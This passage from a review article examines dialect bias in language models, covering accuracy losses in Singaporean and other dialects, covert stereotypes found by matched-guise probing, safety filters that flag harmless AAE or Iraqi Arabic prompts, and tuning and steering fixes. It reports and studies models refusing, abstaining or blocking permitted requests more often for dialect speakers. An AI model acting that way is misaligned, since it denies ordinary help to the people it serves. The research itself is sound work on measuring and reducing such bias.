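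That figure counts only questions that the model got right in SAE. Such questions include lucky guesses, which a model may lose after any change of wording. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 2B gave correct answers to 34.1% of the questions in SAE and 34.1% in Singaporean English. Yet among the questions it had got right in SAE, its accuracy in Singaporean English was 21.6 points lower. The published counts show how both can be true:

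| Model, MMLU in Singaporean English | Right only in SAE | Right only in dialect | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | about 855 | about 855 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 930 | about 605 | about 325 |

Gemma 2B changed its answers without getting worse overall, while GPT-4o mini got worse by 2.8 points on about 11,600 questions. When all questions are counted, not just those answered correctly in SAE, the largest fall on nearly identical sets of questions is 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B in Singaporean English. The nominal fall for Chicano English is larger, at 6.1 points, but it compares the 6,772 questions that the tool changed with the whole set of SAE questions. On the same questions, the fall is about one point.

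Three rules stood out for their effect and because several dialects share them:

- **Existential *it*:** "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", where SAE has *is there*. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points.
- ***Y'all* for *you*:** "can y'all drive with a beer in texas". Accuracy fell by 1.3 points.
- **Missing copula before a noun phrase:** "Alpha emission a type of what?" Accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

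These averages cover all the questions to which each rule applies. GPT-4o mini answered all three examples correctly in SAE and wrongly in dialect. Pan and colleagues report that each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the total dialect loss on the questions where it applied, and for 64% to 85% in the American dialects. Those shares again cover only questions answered correctly in SAE, so they include some answers that any small rewording might have changed. The tool also puts *y'all* where few speakers would, as in a question about what drivers in general may do.

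Still, the existential *it* is what we would expect if poor comprehension were the cause. A reader who knows only SAE will look for something that *it* refers to, and may answer a different question. The missing copula counts against the tokenizer explanation, since deleting *is* leaves the other words intact. Singaporean English also counts against it, because its Multi-VALUE versions typically used fewer tokens than SAE in Elle's measurements, yet models generally lost the most accuracy on it in Pan and colleagues' tests.

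These findings also show that dialect can reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where a model has little opportunity to decline to answer. Declining learned during tuning therefore can't explain most of the loss. But Pan and colleagues did not compare models before and after tuning, so tuning could still have affected how well the models understood each dialect.

### Bias or good calibration

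Suppose a model misreads a dialect and abstains because its confidence is low. Whether to call this bias depends partly on whether the abstention was justified. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

For such a model, abstaining can be the best choice. Say that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

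$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The model should therefore answer when *p* is above 0.5 and abstain when it is below. If *p* is 0.8 for a question asked in SAE and 0.4 for the same question in AAE, answering is worth 0.6 in SAE and −0.2 in AAE. The model then abstains only in AAE, although it applies the same rule to both users. The AAE speaker still gets worse service, which is a bias in the outcome, but the cause is the model's poor comprehension of AAE. Making the model abstain less often would give that user more wrong answers.

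Answer rates on matched SAE prompts show whether a model abstains more because of the dialect, but not whether the extra abstentions were justified.

To find out, researchers could take the questions that the model answered correctly in SAE but declined in AAE, and require it to answer the AAE versions. If it got few right, it had good reason to abstain. If it got nearly all of them right, it had understood the questions and declined anyway, as the tuning hypothesis predicts. Some of the correct SAE answers will have been lucky guesses, so the researchers should also test a second SAE wording of each question to see how much accuracy falls when the dialect stays the same.

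ReDial would suit this test. In its existing results, GPT-5.5 was only three points less accurate in AAE when it reasoned step by step. As a rough guide, then, poor comprehension should justify only a small increase in abstention on similar problems. If the model abstained 20 points more often in AAE, most of that increase would need another explanation.

Models may not detect their own misreadings. In *The Dialect Tax*, models were less accurate on the AAE problems, but their average uncertainty about the text they generated changed by less than 0.03 nats per token. That average could hide high uncertainty at one decisive word. Still, the small change is consistent with the confident wrong answers that models gave in Pidgin, and it gives no evidence that models could identify when to abstain.

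## Judgements about the speaker as a rival explanation

A model might understand a request in AAE without difficulty and still serve the speaker worse, responding with suspicion because its training data associate AAE speakers with laziness, aggression or crime. Such prejudice depends on familiarity with the dialect, since a model can't apply a stereotype about AAE speakers without recognising AAE.

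Prejudice and unfamiliarity could both produce extra refusals in AAE, so researchers have to compare their predictions for other kinds of input:

| Harmless request | If unfamiliarity causes refusals | If prejudice causes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with random typos | More refusals | About the same |
| A rare variety with high prestige | More refusals | About the same |
| A common variety with low prestige | About the same | More refusals |
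| SAE from a user who mentions speaking AAE | About the same | More refusals, unless tuning has taught the model to ignore such statements |

These tests are imperfect. Typos are not entirely neutral, because people look down on bad spelling too. Rarity and stigma also tend to go together, because schools and publishers discourage the varieties they look down on, which leaves less training text in those varieties. A result for AAE alone therefore seldom separates the two explanations.

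### Matched-guise probing

Around 1960, researchers devised the matched-guise technique to measure attitudes that people may not admit to. Participants hear the same message in two accents or languages and then describe each speaker. Because the message is the same, any difference in the descriptions should reflect attitudes to the accent or language.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models. They inserted a tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability of each of 37 adjectives as the next word. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version begins "I am so happy".

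For *n* pairs of tweets, an adjective's association with AAE is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{AAE}_i)}{p(x \mid \text{SAE}_i)}$$

Suppose a model gives *lazy* a probability of 0.3% after an AAE tweet and 0.2% after the SAE version. That pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the probabilities were swapped, it would contribute −0.41.

To measure stereotyping, the researchers took the adjectives that American students had most often applied to African Americans in a 1933 study. They averaged the scores for these adjectives and subtracted the average for the other adjectives. The subtraction matters because unfamiliar text might make all the adjectives more or less likely, which wouldn't be evidence of stereotyping.

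The 12 models they tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most with AAE were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the top five were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*. The researchers call the associations with the dialect covert and those with explicitly named race overt. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments since 1933.

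Dialect also affected the models' decisions in an invented trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. But the researchers compared only the probabilities of two verdicts, so a model could not decline to judge on such thin evidence. The experiment shows that dialect can sway a model's judgement about a person, but it does not show that dialect makes the model less willing to help that person.

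The paired tweets also come from the dataset in which crowd workers often removed swearing from the SAE versions, which could make the AAE speakers seem ruder. A further experiment avoided that problem by using short pairs that differ in a single feature, such as *she be drinking* and *she's usually drinking*. All eight AAE features tested evoked the stereotypes, most strongly the habitual *be* and most weakly the missing *-s*.

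### Stereotypes and strange text

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models responded negatively to any departure from SAE. They altered SAE tweets by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words. The altered text was much harder for GPT-2 to predict than AAE (average perplexity 882 compared with 339). Yet across the three older model families in this test, it evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly as AAE did (0.048 compared with 0.097). An invented error, *he am going*, did not evoke them at all.

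This is good evidence that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of the stereotypes. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, since half the effect remained with random errors. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some of those errors resemble AAE, such as a deleted *is*.

On a set of short stories, Appalachian English evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as AAE, and Indian English had no significant effect on average. This pattern fits an explanation based on prejudice, because Americans hold some similar stereotypes about Appalachians. In RoBERTa, however, Indian English had nearly as strong an effect as AAE (0.046 compared with 0.053), so its effect differed greatly between models.

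Larger models predicted AAE better, but their stereotypes were no weaker. Between the smallest and largest versions of T5, a measure similar to perplexity fell from 89 to 21 on AAE tweets, while stereotype strength rose from 0.005 to 0.113. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, and GPT-2's stereotype strength hardly changed. If the stereotypes came from unfamiliarity, they should have weakened as the models got better at predicting the dialect.

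### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. Favourability in this table is the average rating of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
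| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widened the gap between what models express openly about African Americans and what they associate with AAE. The gap widened because both overt measures improved significantly, while neither covert measure changed significantly.

Their explanation is that developers and judges notice open racism and train it out, but few look for prejudice about dialect. Common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers equally. This is plausible, but OpenAI changed other parts of the training between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 besides adding human feedback, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

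*Aligning to What?* comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning, because the researchers did the tuning themselves. They applied matched-guise probing to two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, before and after tuning. They mainly used Anthropic's public preference dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For Llama, they compared DPO with a second method that needs no reward model and with reinforcement learning from a reward model's scores. They also tried adding SFT before DPO, training for longer, and using other preference datasets.

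The table shows how much DPO changed the association of personality traits with AAE or, in the last column, with Black people. Each entry gives the average change across traits, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Paired tweets | Unpaired tweets | Race named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.175 (0.031) | −0.026 (0.201) | −0.365 (0.232) |
| Llama 3 8B, with SFT first | 0.053 (0.005) | 0.044 (0.005) | −0.032 (0.005) |
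| Llama 3 8B, preference data in AAE | 0.157 (0.020) | 0.257 (0.079) | 0.007 (0.014) |
| Llama 3 8B, half the data in AAE | 0.106 (0.020) | 0.143 (0.038) | −0.091 (0.019) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 (0.003) | −0.028 (0.007) | −0.116 (0.029) |

The small standard deviation shows that nearly all the traits moved together, so the change of 0.175 does not indicate a large increase in bias. After DPO, Llama was about 19% more likely than before to follow an AAE tweet with any given trait, relative to the SAE version, whether the trait was flattering or not. Prejudice depends on which traits the model associates with which dialect, and those associations barely changed on the paired tweets. Training on synthetic AAE had much the same effect.

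The unpaired tweets are an exception. When the researchers skipped SFT, Llama's scores on them changed by quite different amounts for different traits. The standard deviation of these changes was 0.201 without SFT and 0.005 with SFT first. The researchers say SFT "calcified" the biases.

Their results also complicate Hofmann and colleagues' account. Before tuning, Llama 3 associated AAE with both the most favourable and the least favourable traits, and SAE with the neutral ones. When the prompt named race, all the models associated mostly unfavourable traits with African Americans, unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose overt stereotypes were favourable.

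The researchers used light tuning that updated only a small set of added parameters, and their preference data did not target dialect prejudice. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more tuning, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike on the paired tweets. It also associated nearly all traits more with SAE, which the researchers count as a new bias. Extensive tuning may therefore weaken covert stereotypes, even if an ordinary round of DPO doesn't.

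Together, the two studies suggest that these associations mostly come from pretraining. If they cause refusals, preference tuning could have taught the model to decline requests from people who seem dangerous, while the prejudice about who seems dangerous could have existed before tuning.

### Race, prestige and rarity

A bias against AAE could reflect the race of its speakers or the low prestige of the dialect. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed a study to separate these two explanations. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at AIES 2026, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

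*Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a study in which researchers created 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. The researchers measured how strongly the models relied on adjectives such as *reliable*, *trustworthy*, *shady* and *unstable*, and collected over half a million scores.

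Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English help separate the effects of race and prestige because both suggest a Black speaker but they differ in prestige. Models that responded only to race should judge speakers of both more harshly than SAE speakers, while models that responded only to prestige should judge Pidgin speakers more harshly than Nigerian Standard English speakers. Dalhousie News reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes, which extends the earlier finding beyond AAE and to newer models.

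Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the meaning stays the same. But the dialect's reputation, its rarity, or both could cause that difference. Nigerian Pidgin is less prestigious than Nigerian Standard English and also further from the English that dominates training data. Separating these causes would require a control such as the random errors in Hofmann and colleagues' study.

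Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed both researchers. Abdullah explained that the bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary tests of its replies will miss it. Probing is therefore valuable, but its results are limited evidence about refusals, because a model can give *shady* a slightly higher probability after Pidgin without ever declining a request in Pidgin.

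Results on accents are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which people with different accents read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave the Chinese and Nigerian readers lower scores than the British and American ones. The lower-scoring accents may be less prestigious, rarer in the models' training data, or both.

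### Filters that make opposite mistakes

Prejudice can also enter a system through labels. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators of several widely used datasets had disproportionately marked tweets with AAE features as offensive, and that classifiers trained on those labels learned the same pattern. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in AAE. Those classifiers are now old, but the study shows how annotators' misunderstanding of a dialect can bias a model trained on their labels.

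*Not Safe for All* tested more recent filters, which screen prompts for image generators. GPT-5.4 translated 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts into five dialects. The table shows how often three filters flagged the SAE prompts and by how many percentage points that rate changed in each dialect.

| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI's filter, harmful |
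|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | +16.8 | +16.5 | +15.1 | −3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | +4.5 | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| Singlish | +5.7 | +2.4 | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | +1.6 | +4.4 | −4.6 |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged both harmless and harmful prompts more often in AAE, as if the dialect itself were a sign of danger. OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in dialect, while its false alarms stayed close to zero. That pattern looks more like a failure to detect signs of harm that the filter would detect in SAE.

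The typo comparison supports that reading. Typos that altered the SAE prompts as much as AAE did left NSFW-T's false alarms almost unchanged (+0.03 points), so strange text in general does not explain its reaction to AAE. For OpenAI's filter, typos lowered detection by over a third as much as AAE did and about 60% as much as Jamaican English did, so unfamiliarity could explain a good part of that filter's errors.

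The researchers conclude that the filters wrongly attribute toxicity to marginalised dialects, citing the near-zero results for Indian English. But Jamaican English is also stigmatised, and NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in it less often than in SAE. Prejudice explains the results for PromptGuard even less well. This safeguard modifies the prompt's representation instead of blocking the prompt. By a rough measure based on image similarity, it spoiled harmless images more often in all five dialects than in SAE, by 20 points for Indian English and up to 30 for Chicano English.

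The translations may also have added more than dialect. In one harmful prompt, a boy who is "exhausted" in SAE becomes "tired as hell" in AAE, and in a harmless one a skateboarder does "a sick jump trick". A filter could react to *hell* or *sick* without any prejudice about grammar. The researchers checked the prompts by translating them back into SAE, but that could remove the words that caused the reaction.

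Their training experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that prejudice explains everything. They trained DistilBERT, the small language model on which NSFW-T is based, on SAE prompts alone. Its false alarm rate on dialect prompts then differed from its rate on SAE prompts by 11.5 points on average. The training data contained no AAE, so it had no harmless AAE prompts labelled as harmful. When dialect made up 1% of the training prompts (roughly 40 examples), the gap fell to about 0.1 points.

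Too little exposure can therefore produce a bias that looks like prejudice. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, so the classifier may have learned to treat caption-like wording as safe. Typos would leave most of that wording intact, while a dialect rewrite would remove it. DistilBERT could also have learned during pretraining to associate AAE with offensive language, and the new examples could then have corrected that association.

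### How biased labels could produce refusals

Biased labels could reach a chat model in several ways. A human or model judge might classify a harmless AAE request as hostile and rate the refusal higher. A developer might also sort prompts with a toxicity classifier and make refusals the preferred answers to the ones it flags.

Suppose judges prefer the refusal for 10% of harmless SAE requests and 20% of the same requests in AAE. The odds of preferring it are 1 to 9 in SAE and 1 to 4 in AAE, or 2.25 times as high. A reward model that learned this exactly would raise the score for declining, relative to answering, by log 2.25 (0.81 points) in AAE. If the starting model treated both versions alike and β were 0.5, the effect on the best chat model's odds of declining would be

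$$\exp\left(\frac{0.81}{0.5}\right) = 2.25^2 \approx 5.1$$

The model's odds of declining would be about five times as high for a request in AAE, even if it understood AAE perfectly. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest bias among judges could become a large difference in replies.

Scarce dialect data would also make a biased rule harder to learn from labels, whereas in the out-of-distribution explanation scarcity causes the problem. The preference data examined so far contain very few dialect prompts, and adding more AAE prompts labelled by the same judges would make the rule easier to learn. Scarcity matters less if the prejudice comes from pretraining, because the reward model may already associate AAE with aggression before it is trained on any labels. There is no direct evidence that either process has caused refusals in a chat model.

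### Which explanation fits which results

The results so far don't all favour the same explanation:

| Result | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| AAE evokes stronger stereotypes than random errors that are harder to predict | Prejudice |
| Three chat models generally rate AAE tweets lower on good traits and higher on bad ones | Prejudice |
| Claude 3 Opus declined more questions when a biography described a foreigner with little education | Prejudice |
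| OpenAI's filter misses more harmful prompts in dialect, and also in text with typos | Unfamiliarity |
| PromptGuard spoils more harmless images in all five dialects | Unfamiliarity |
| Anthropic's filter blocked everyday Iraqi words as a cybersecurity risk | Unfamiliarity |
| NSFW-T flags harmless AAE more often, but not harmless text with typos | Either, depending on what the filter learned |
| Models favour SAE continuations even after AAE text | Either |
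| A base model matches British spelling more than AAE | Either |

Unfamiliarity explains the Iraqi case better than judgements about the speaker do, because no obvious stereotype connects a tea house with hacking. A general suspicion of Arabic wouldn't explain it well either, since the filter blocked none of the questions in Modern Standard Arabic. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found a preference for SAE continuations, which fits both explanations because SAE is more common and more prestigious than AAE. British spelling is also more common and more prestigious than AAE.

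Neither explanation predicts the small and inconsistent differences in how often chat models decline AAE and SAE requests. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, DeepSeek-V3 rated AAE speakers as much less articulate but refused almost none of the tweets in either variety. A model can evidently rate a speaker poorly when asked and still do what the speaker requests.

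## What happens when dialect is added to tuning

If a lack of dialect in the tuning data causes the bias, adding dialect should reduce it. If adding plenty of dialect brings no improvement, that counts against the hypothesis. An improvement is weaker evidence in its favour, because extra training can compensate for a bias that has another cause.

Researchers have tried several interventions of this kind, but they have mostly measured how models write or how well they classify text, rather than how often they refuse requests. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* is an exception, and its training left the gap in Llama's refusals almost unchanged.

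### Adding dialect pairs to the preference data

Kou and colleagues found that DPO makes replies more standard, and they tested whether different preference data would change this. They started from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and repeated its DPO stage with 120,000 of the original preference pairs, plus up to 60,000 new ones. Each new pair had a request in AAE or Singlish and two replies with the same content, one in SAE and one in the user's dialect, which was labeled as better. They trained control models on the same requests with two SAE replies.

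The new pairs contained only some of each dialect's features. The researchers tested the models on the remaining features to see whether the models had learned to follow the user's dialect in general or only to reproduce particular forms. The table shows the convergence ratio on those held-out features.

| New pairs | Share of all pairs | Trained on dialect replies | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | – |
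| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.001 | – |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.047 | 0.005 |

The difference at 20,000 pairs could easily be chance. At 60,000 pairs, an amount the researchers added after registering their plans, convergence was higher than in the control in all four training runs, but the difference varied widely, from 0.023 to 0.090.

The largest dose also had side effects. The models used 0.10 to 1.06 dialect features per 100 words when replying to people who had written in SAE, while the controls used none. Replies to Singlish users contained 1.07 to 9.47 times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages, which at the upper end is close to caricature. Replies to AAE users contained less than half as many as the users' messages.

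Making dialect 14% of the preference data had almost no effect, so scarcity alone seems a poor explanation for why OLMo replies in SAE. The filter trained for *Not Safe for All* needed only 1% dialect data to nearly close its dialect gap. But that filter only had to learn that dialect prompts could be harmless, whereas OLMo had to learn a new way of writing while 120,000 other pairs rewarded ordinary replies.

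The control models are more relevant to refusals because they trained on up to 60,000 dialect requests with ordinary SAE replies, the kind of data that is missing under the hypothesis. If they refused fewer AAE requests than the model with no new pairs, that would be direct evidence for the hypothesis. Kou and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### Calibrated pairs

Pairs that always reward the dialect reply do nothing to discourage exaggeration. Kou and colleagues therefore designed "calibrated accommodation pairs", which also penalise too much dialect. Suppose the user is the AAE speaker who asked about a cancelled budget and a sister who loves the movies. Three invented replies show how the pairs work:

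- **Standard:** "The budget has been canceled, so talk to your sister. She doesn't need any tickets to have fun. You can both watch a movie at home."
- **Matched:** "The budget been canceled, so talk to your sister. She doesn't need any tickets to have fun. You can both watch a movie at home."
- **Heavy:** "The budget been canceled, so talk to your sister. She don't need no tickets to have fun. Y'all can watch a movie at home."

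The matched reply uses dialect about as densely as the user did, and the heavy reply uses it in every sentence. The researchers combined such replies into three kinds of pair:

| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | What the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | Matched | Standard | Ignoring the user's dialect |
| AAE | Matched | Heavy | Exaggerating the user's dialect |
| SAE | Standard | Heavy | Imposing dialect on an SAE user |

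Half of the 60,000 new pairs discouraged ignoring the dialect, and the rest were split evenly between the other two mistakes. The next table compares the results with those of one-sided pairs, which only reward dialect. Kou and colleagues fixed a formatting problem in their software after the original experiment, so they also rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the corrected version. The first two columns of results show differences from the control.

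| New pairs | Convergence on held-out features | Dialect features per 100 words for SAE users | Singlish in replies, relative to the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, original | +0.043 | +0.560 | 2.59 times |
| One-sided, rebuilt | +0.201 | +0.378 | 10.41 times |
| Calibrated | +0.173 | +0.001 | 0.79 times |

Calibrated pairs raised convergence about as much as the rebuilt one-sided pairs, without making the model use dialect with SAE users. When the researchers left out the pairs against exaggeration, convergence rose by 0.583, but the model again used some dialect with SAE users.

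The method still failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. Replies to AAE users contained only 17% as much dialect as the users' messages. When users explicitly asked for Standard English, the model still added 0.68 dialect features per 100 words. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, convergence rose by 0.017, short of the 0.02 they had required.

These experiments show that preference data can make a model's behaviour depend on the user's dialect. They are weaker evidence about what caused the original behaviour. In one run, SFT on the matched replies had no lasting effect on convergence, but the model then went through DPO with only SAE replies, which could have undone what it had learned. This result therefore doesn't establish that preference tuning has a special role.

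### Adding dialect at other stages

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) added dialect both before and during tuning. They continued pretraining three open models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties. They then trained one version of each model with SFT on ordinary instruction data, followed by preference tuning that rewarded Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Other versions used a single variety for both SFT and preference tuning.

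The researchers tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, which puts the same tasks into AAE. The dialect gap is the GLUE score minus the VALUE score. The table shows this gap in percentage points for the version with ordinary SFT data.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
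| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

The gap between SAE and AAE narrowed in all three models, but partly because they got worse at SAE. By the end of SFT, Gemma had lost 12.0 points on GLUE and 9.1 on VALUE. Only Qwen improved much on the AAE tasks, from 56.1% to 65.6%.

The SFT step is the most relevant to the hypothesis. Its data had no added dialect, yet the gap narrowed in every model. In the word-guessing study by Ryan and colleagues, SFT widened the gaps between dialects, so ordinary tuning data doesn't always have the same effect. The earlier training on dialect text may have helped here, but the experiment had no comparison model without that training.

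In this version, preference tuning changed the GLUE and VALUE scores by less than two points, but it visibly changed how the models wrote. Native and near-native speakers judged Llama's replies more dialectal when the tuning had targeted a single variety. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that optimised most aggressively for the dialect reward, produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three model families, and people did not find its replies the most dialectal. The reward came largely from a classifier that detects dialect features, so the models seem to have learned to score well on it without writing convincing dialect.

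Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) report a much larger improvement in *DialectLLM*. They used rules that native speakers had checked to generate parallel conversations in nine national varieties of English, and trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B on them. Accuracy on one-turn conversations rose from about 30% to about 90%.

That figure comes from multiple-choice questions in which the model had to name the dialect or pick the reply that suited it, so it doesn't measure how well the model answers a dialect speaker's request. The test conversations also came from the same process as the training data, though they were built around different words. On naturally occurring text, Qwen's accuracy at naming the variety rose from 38.9% to 58.3%, a smaller but more convincing gain.

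Training on one task did not always help with the other. Training Qwen to pick suitable replies made it 16 to 19.5 percentage points better at naming the dialect in one-turn conversations, but training it to name the dialect made it about 10.6 points worse at picking replies. These results, like those on ReDial, suggest that teaching a model to recognise a dialect may do little to help the people who speak it.

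### Steering a model without retraining it

The method in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* involves no further training. The researchers changed the activations of six tuned models while the models were running, in four steps:

1. They computed the dialect direction for each layer, as described earlier, and scaled it to length 1.
2. They added random noise to the AAE features in 1,200 other sentences, then restored the original hidden state at one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to shift the model's preference towards AAE continuations.
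3. They added the dialect direction to the hidden states in those four layers, giving more weight to the layers that had mattered most.
4. They chose the strength of the change using 1,000 new pairs, then tested the result on another 2,000.

In symbols, the hidden state *h* at layer *l* becomes

$$h'_l = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, \hat{v}_l$$

where $\hat{v}_l$ is the dialect direction, $w_l$ is the layer's weight and β is the overall strength. The table shows how often each model picked the AAE continuation of an AAE text over the SAE one. The strongest alternative was LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, which the researchers applied to continuations that matched the dialect of the text.

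| Model | Unchanged | After LoRA | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering changed the models' choices after SAE texts by less than 3 percentage points, and their scores in general knowledge and mathematics by at most 2.5. It also made them label the sentiment of AAE and SAE versions of a text more consistently. Three native AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations of 200 texts without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered version the better dialect match in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They flagged the steered version as exaggerated in 5.1% of cases, compared with 35.2% for the unsteered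 one.

Steering does not change a model's parameters, so these models must already have been able to continue a text in AAE. Their preference for SAE is therefore at least partly a default rather than a lack of knowledge. Similarly, OLMo-2-7B produced many AAE features when users asked for them but almost none otherwise. Steering also keeps the user's wording, unlike rephrasing a request in SAE.

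The preference for SAE seems to be spread across layers. Steering four randomly chosen layers achieved roughly 30% to 70% of the reduction in overall preference that steering the selected layers achieved. Repeating the procedure on each checkpoint of one training run would help show whether tuning created the preference.

Researchers could also use steering to test the hypothesis more directly, by subtracting the dialect direction while a model reads AAE requests and checking whether it refuses fewer of them. If it did, and subtracting random directions of the same size didn't also reduce refusals, that would suggest the model had been responding to the dialect itself.

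### When a familiar language brings more abstention

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, found that two models abstained more after being trained on a language. If unfamiliar language makes models abstain, this training should have made them abstain less. They translated 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable ones from English into French and Greek. The models tested included two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had adapted, one to French and one to Greek.

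When the instructions allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, the French and Greek versions of Llama each gave that answer most often in the language they were adapted to. Each correctly labeled more of the unsolvable problems in that language than in English, but also wrongly labeled more of the solvable ones as unsolvable. The original Llama identified more unsolvable problems in English than in French or Greek, the less familiar languages.

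Differences in ability don't easily explain this, since the French version solved 7.4% of the solvable problems in French and 7.7% in English under ordinary instructions. The adaptation may have changed more than the model's familiarity with French, for instance by teaching it to follow the new instructions more closely in that language. The effect also depended on the prompt, because most of the models rarely abstained when told only to solve the problem.

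Other results in the study fit the hypothesis better. When the instructions allowed abstention, Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3 models wrongly abstained more often in French and Greek than in English. But under ordinary instructions, the Qwen3 models wrongly abstained less often in Greek than in English. These results compare separate languages rather than dialects. No single rule linking familiarity to abstention fits all of the results.

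### Understanding a dialect or replying in it

Researchers also disagree about what adding dialect should achieve. Painter and colleagues argue that a model that understands every variety but writes only one solves only half the problem. In their example, three people ask about a late parcel in Indian, Northern British and Australian English, and a typical model understands them all but answers each in standard American English. They think every speaker should have the option of a reply in their own variety, though not everyone needs one.

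Oh and colleagues distinguish more sharply between what a model should understand and what it should write. The native speakers who checked their rules thought that models should not reproduce up to 90% of a dialect's catalogued grammatical features, depending on the dialect. Other speakers of six varieties then compared replies written with and without this restriction, and preferred the restricted version in about 81% of cases and the fuller dialect in about 4%. The study did not cover AAE.

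In the closest thing to a poll on AAE, *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE how a model should write in seven situations, including work assistants, customer service and text messages. Most favoured either standard English or an option to switch between the two. Respondents leaned towards standard English in formal settings such as email and were more open to AAE in casual ones. They found automatic adaptation to the user's dialect more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere.

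Interviews in *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) help to explain the caution. Thirteen Black Americans wrote a piece of gossip as if texting a close friend, and ChatGPT continued it in what was meant to be the same style. One participant gave it an "A for effort". Another called the imitation "almost disrespectful" and compared it to Black characters in films from the 1970s. But two others wanted AI tools to be able to use AAE, and one of them said this would make the tools "more inclusive for a broader range of users".

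Participants agreed more about wanting to be understood. Several complained that autocorrect changed their words, and one said of such tools that "it wasn't built for us". The participant who disliked ChatGPT's imitation still wanted AI to understand AAE, and thought it might sometimes reply in AAE if it avoided stereotypes. The interviews covered few people, most with degrees, and many complaints were about autocorrect, not chat models.

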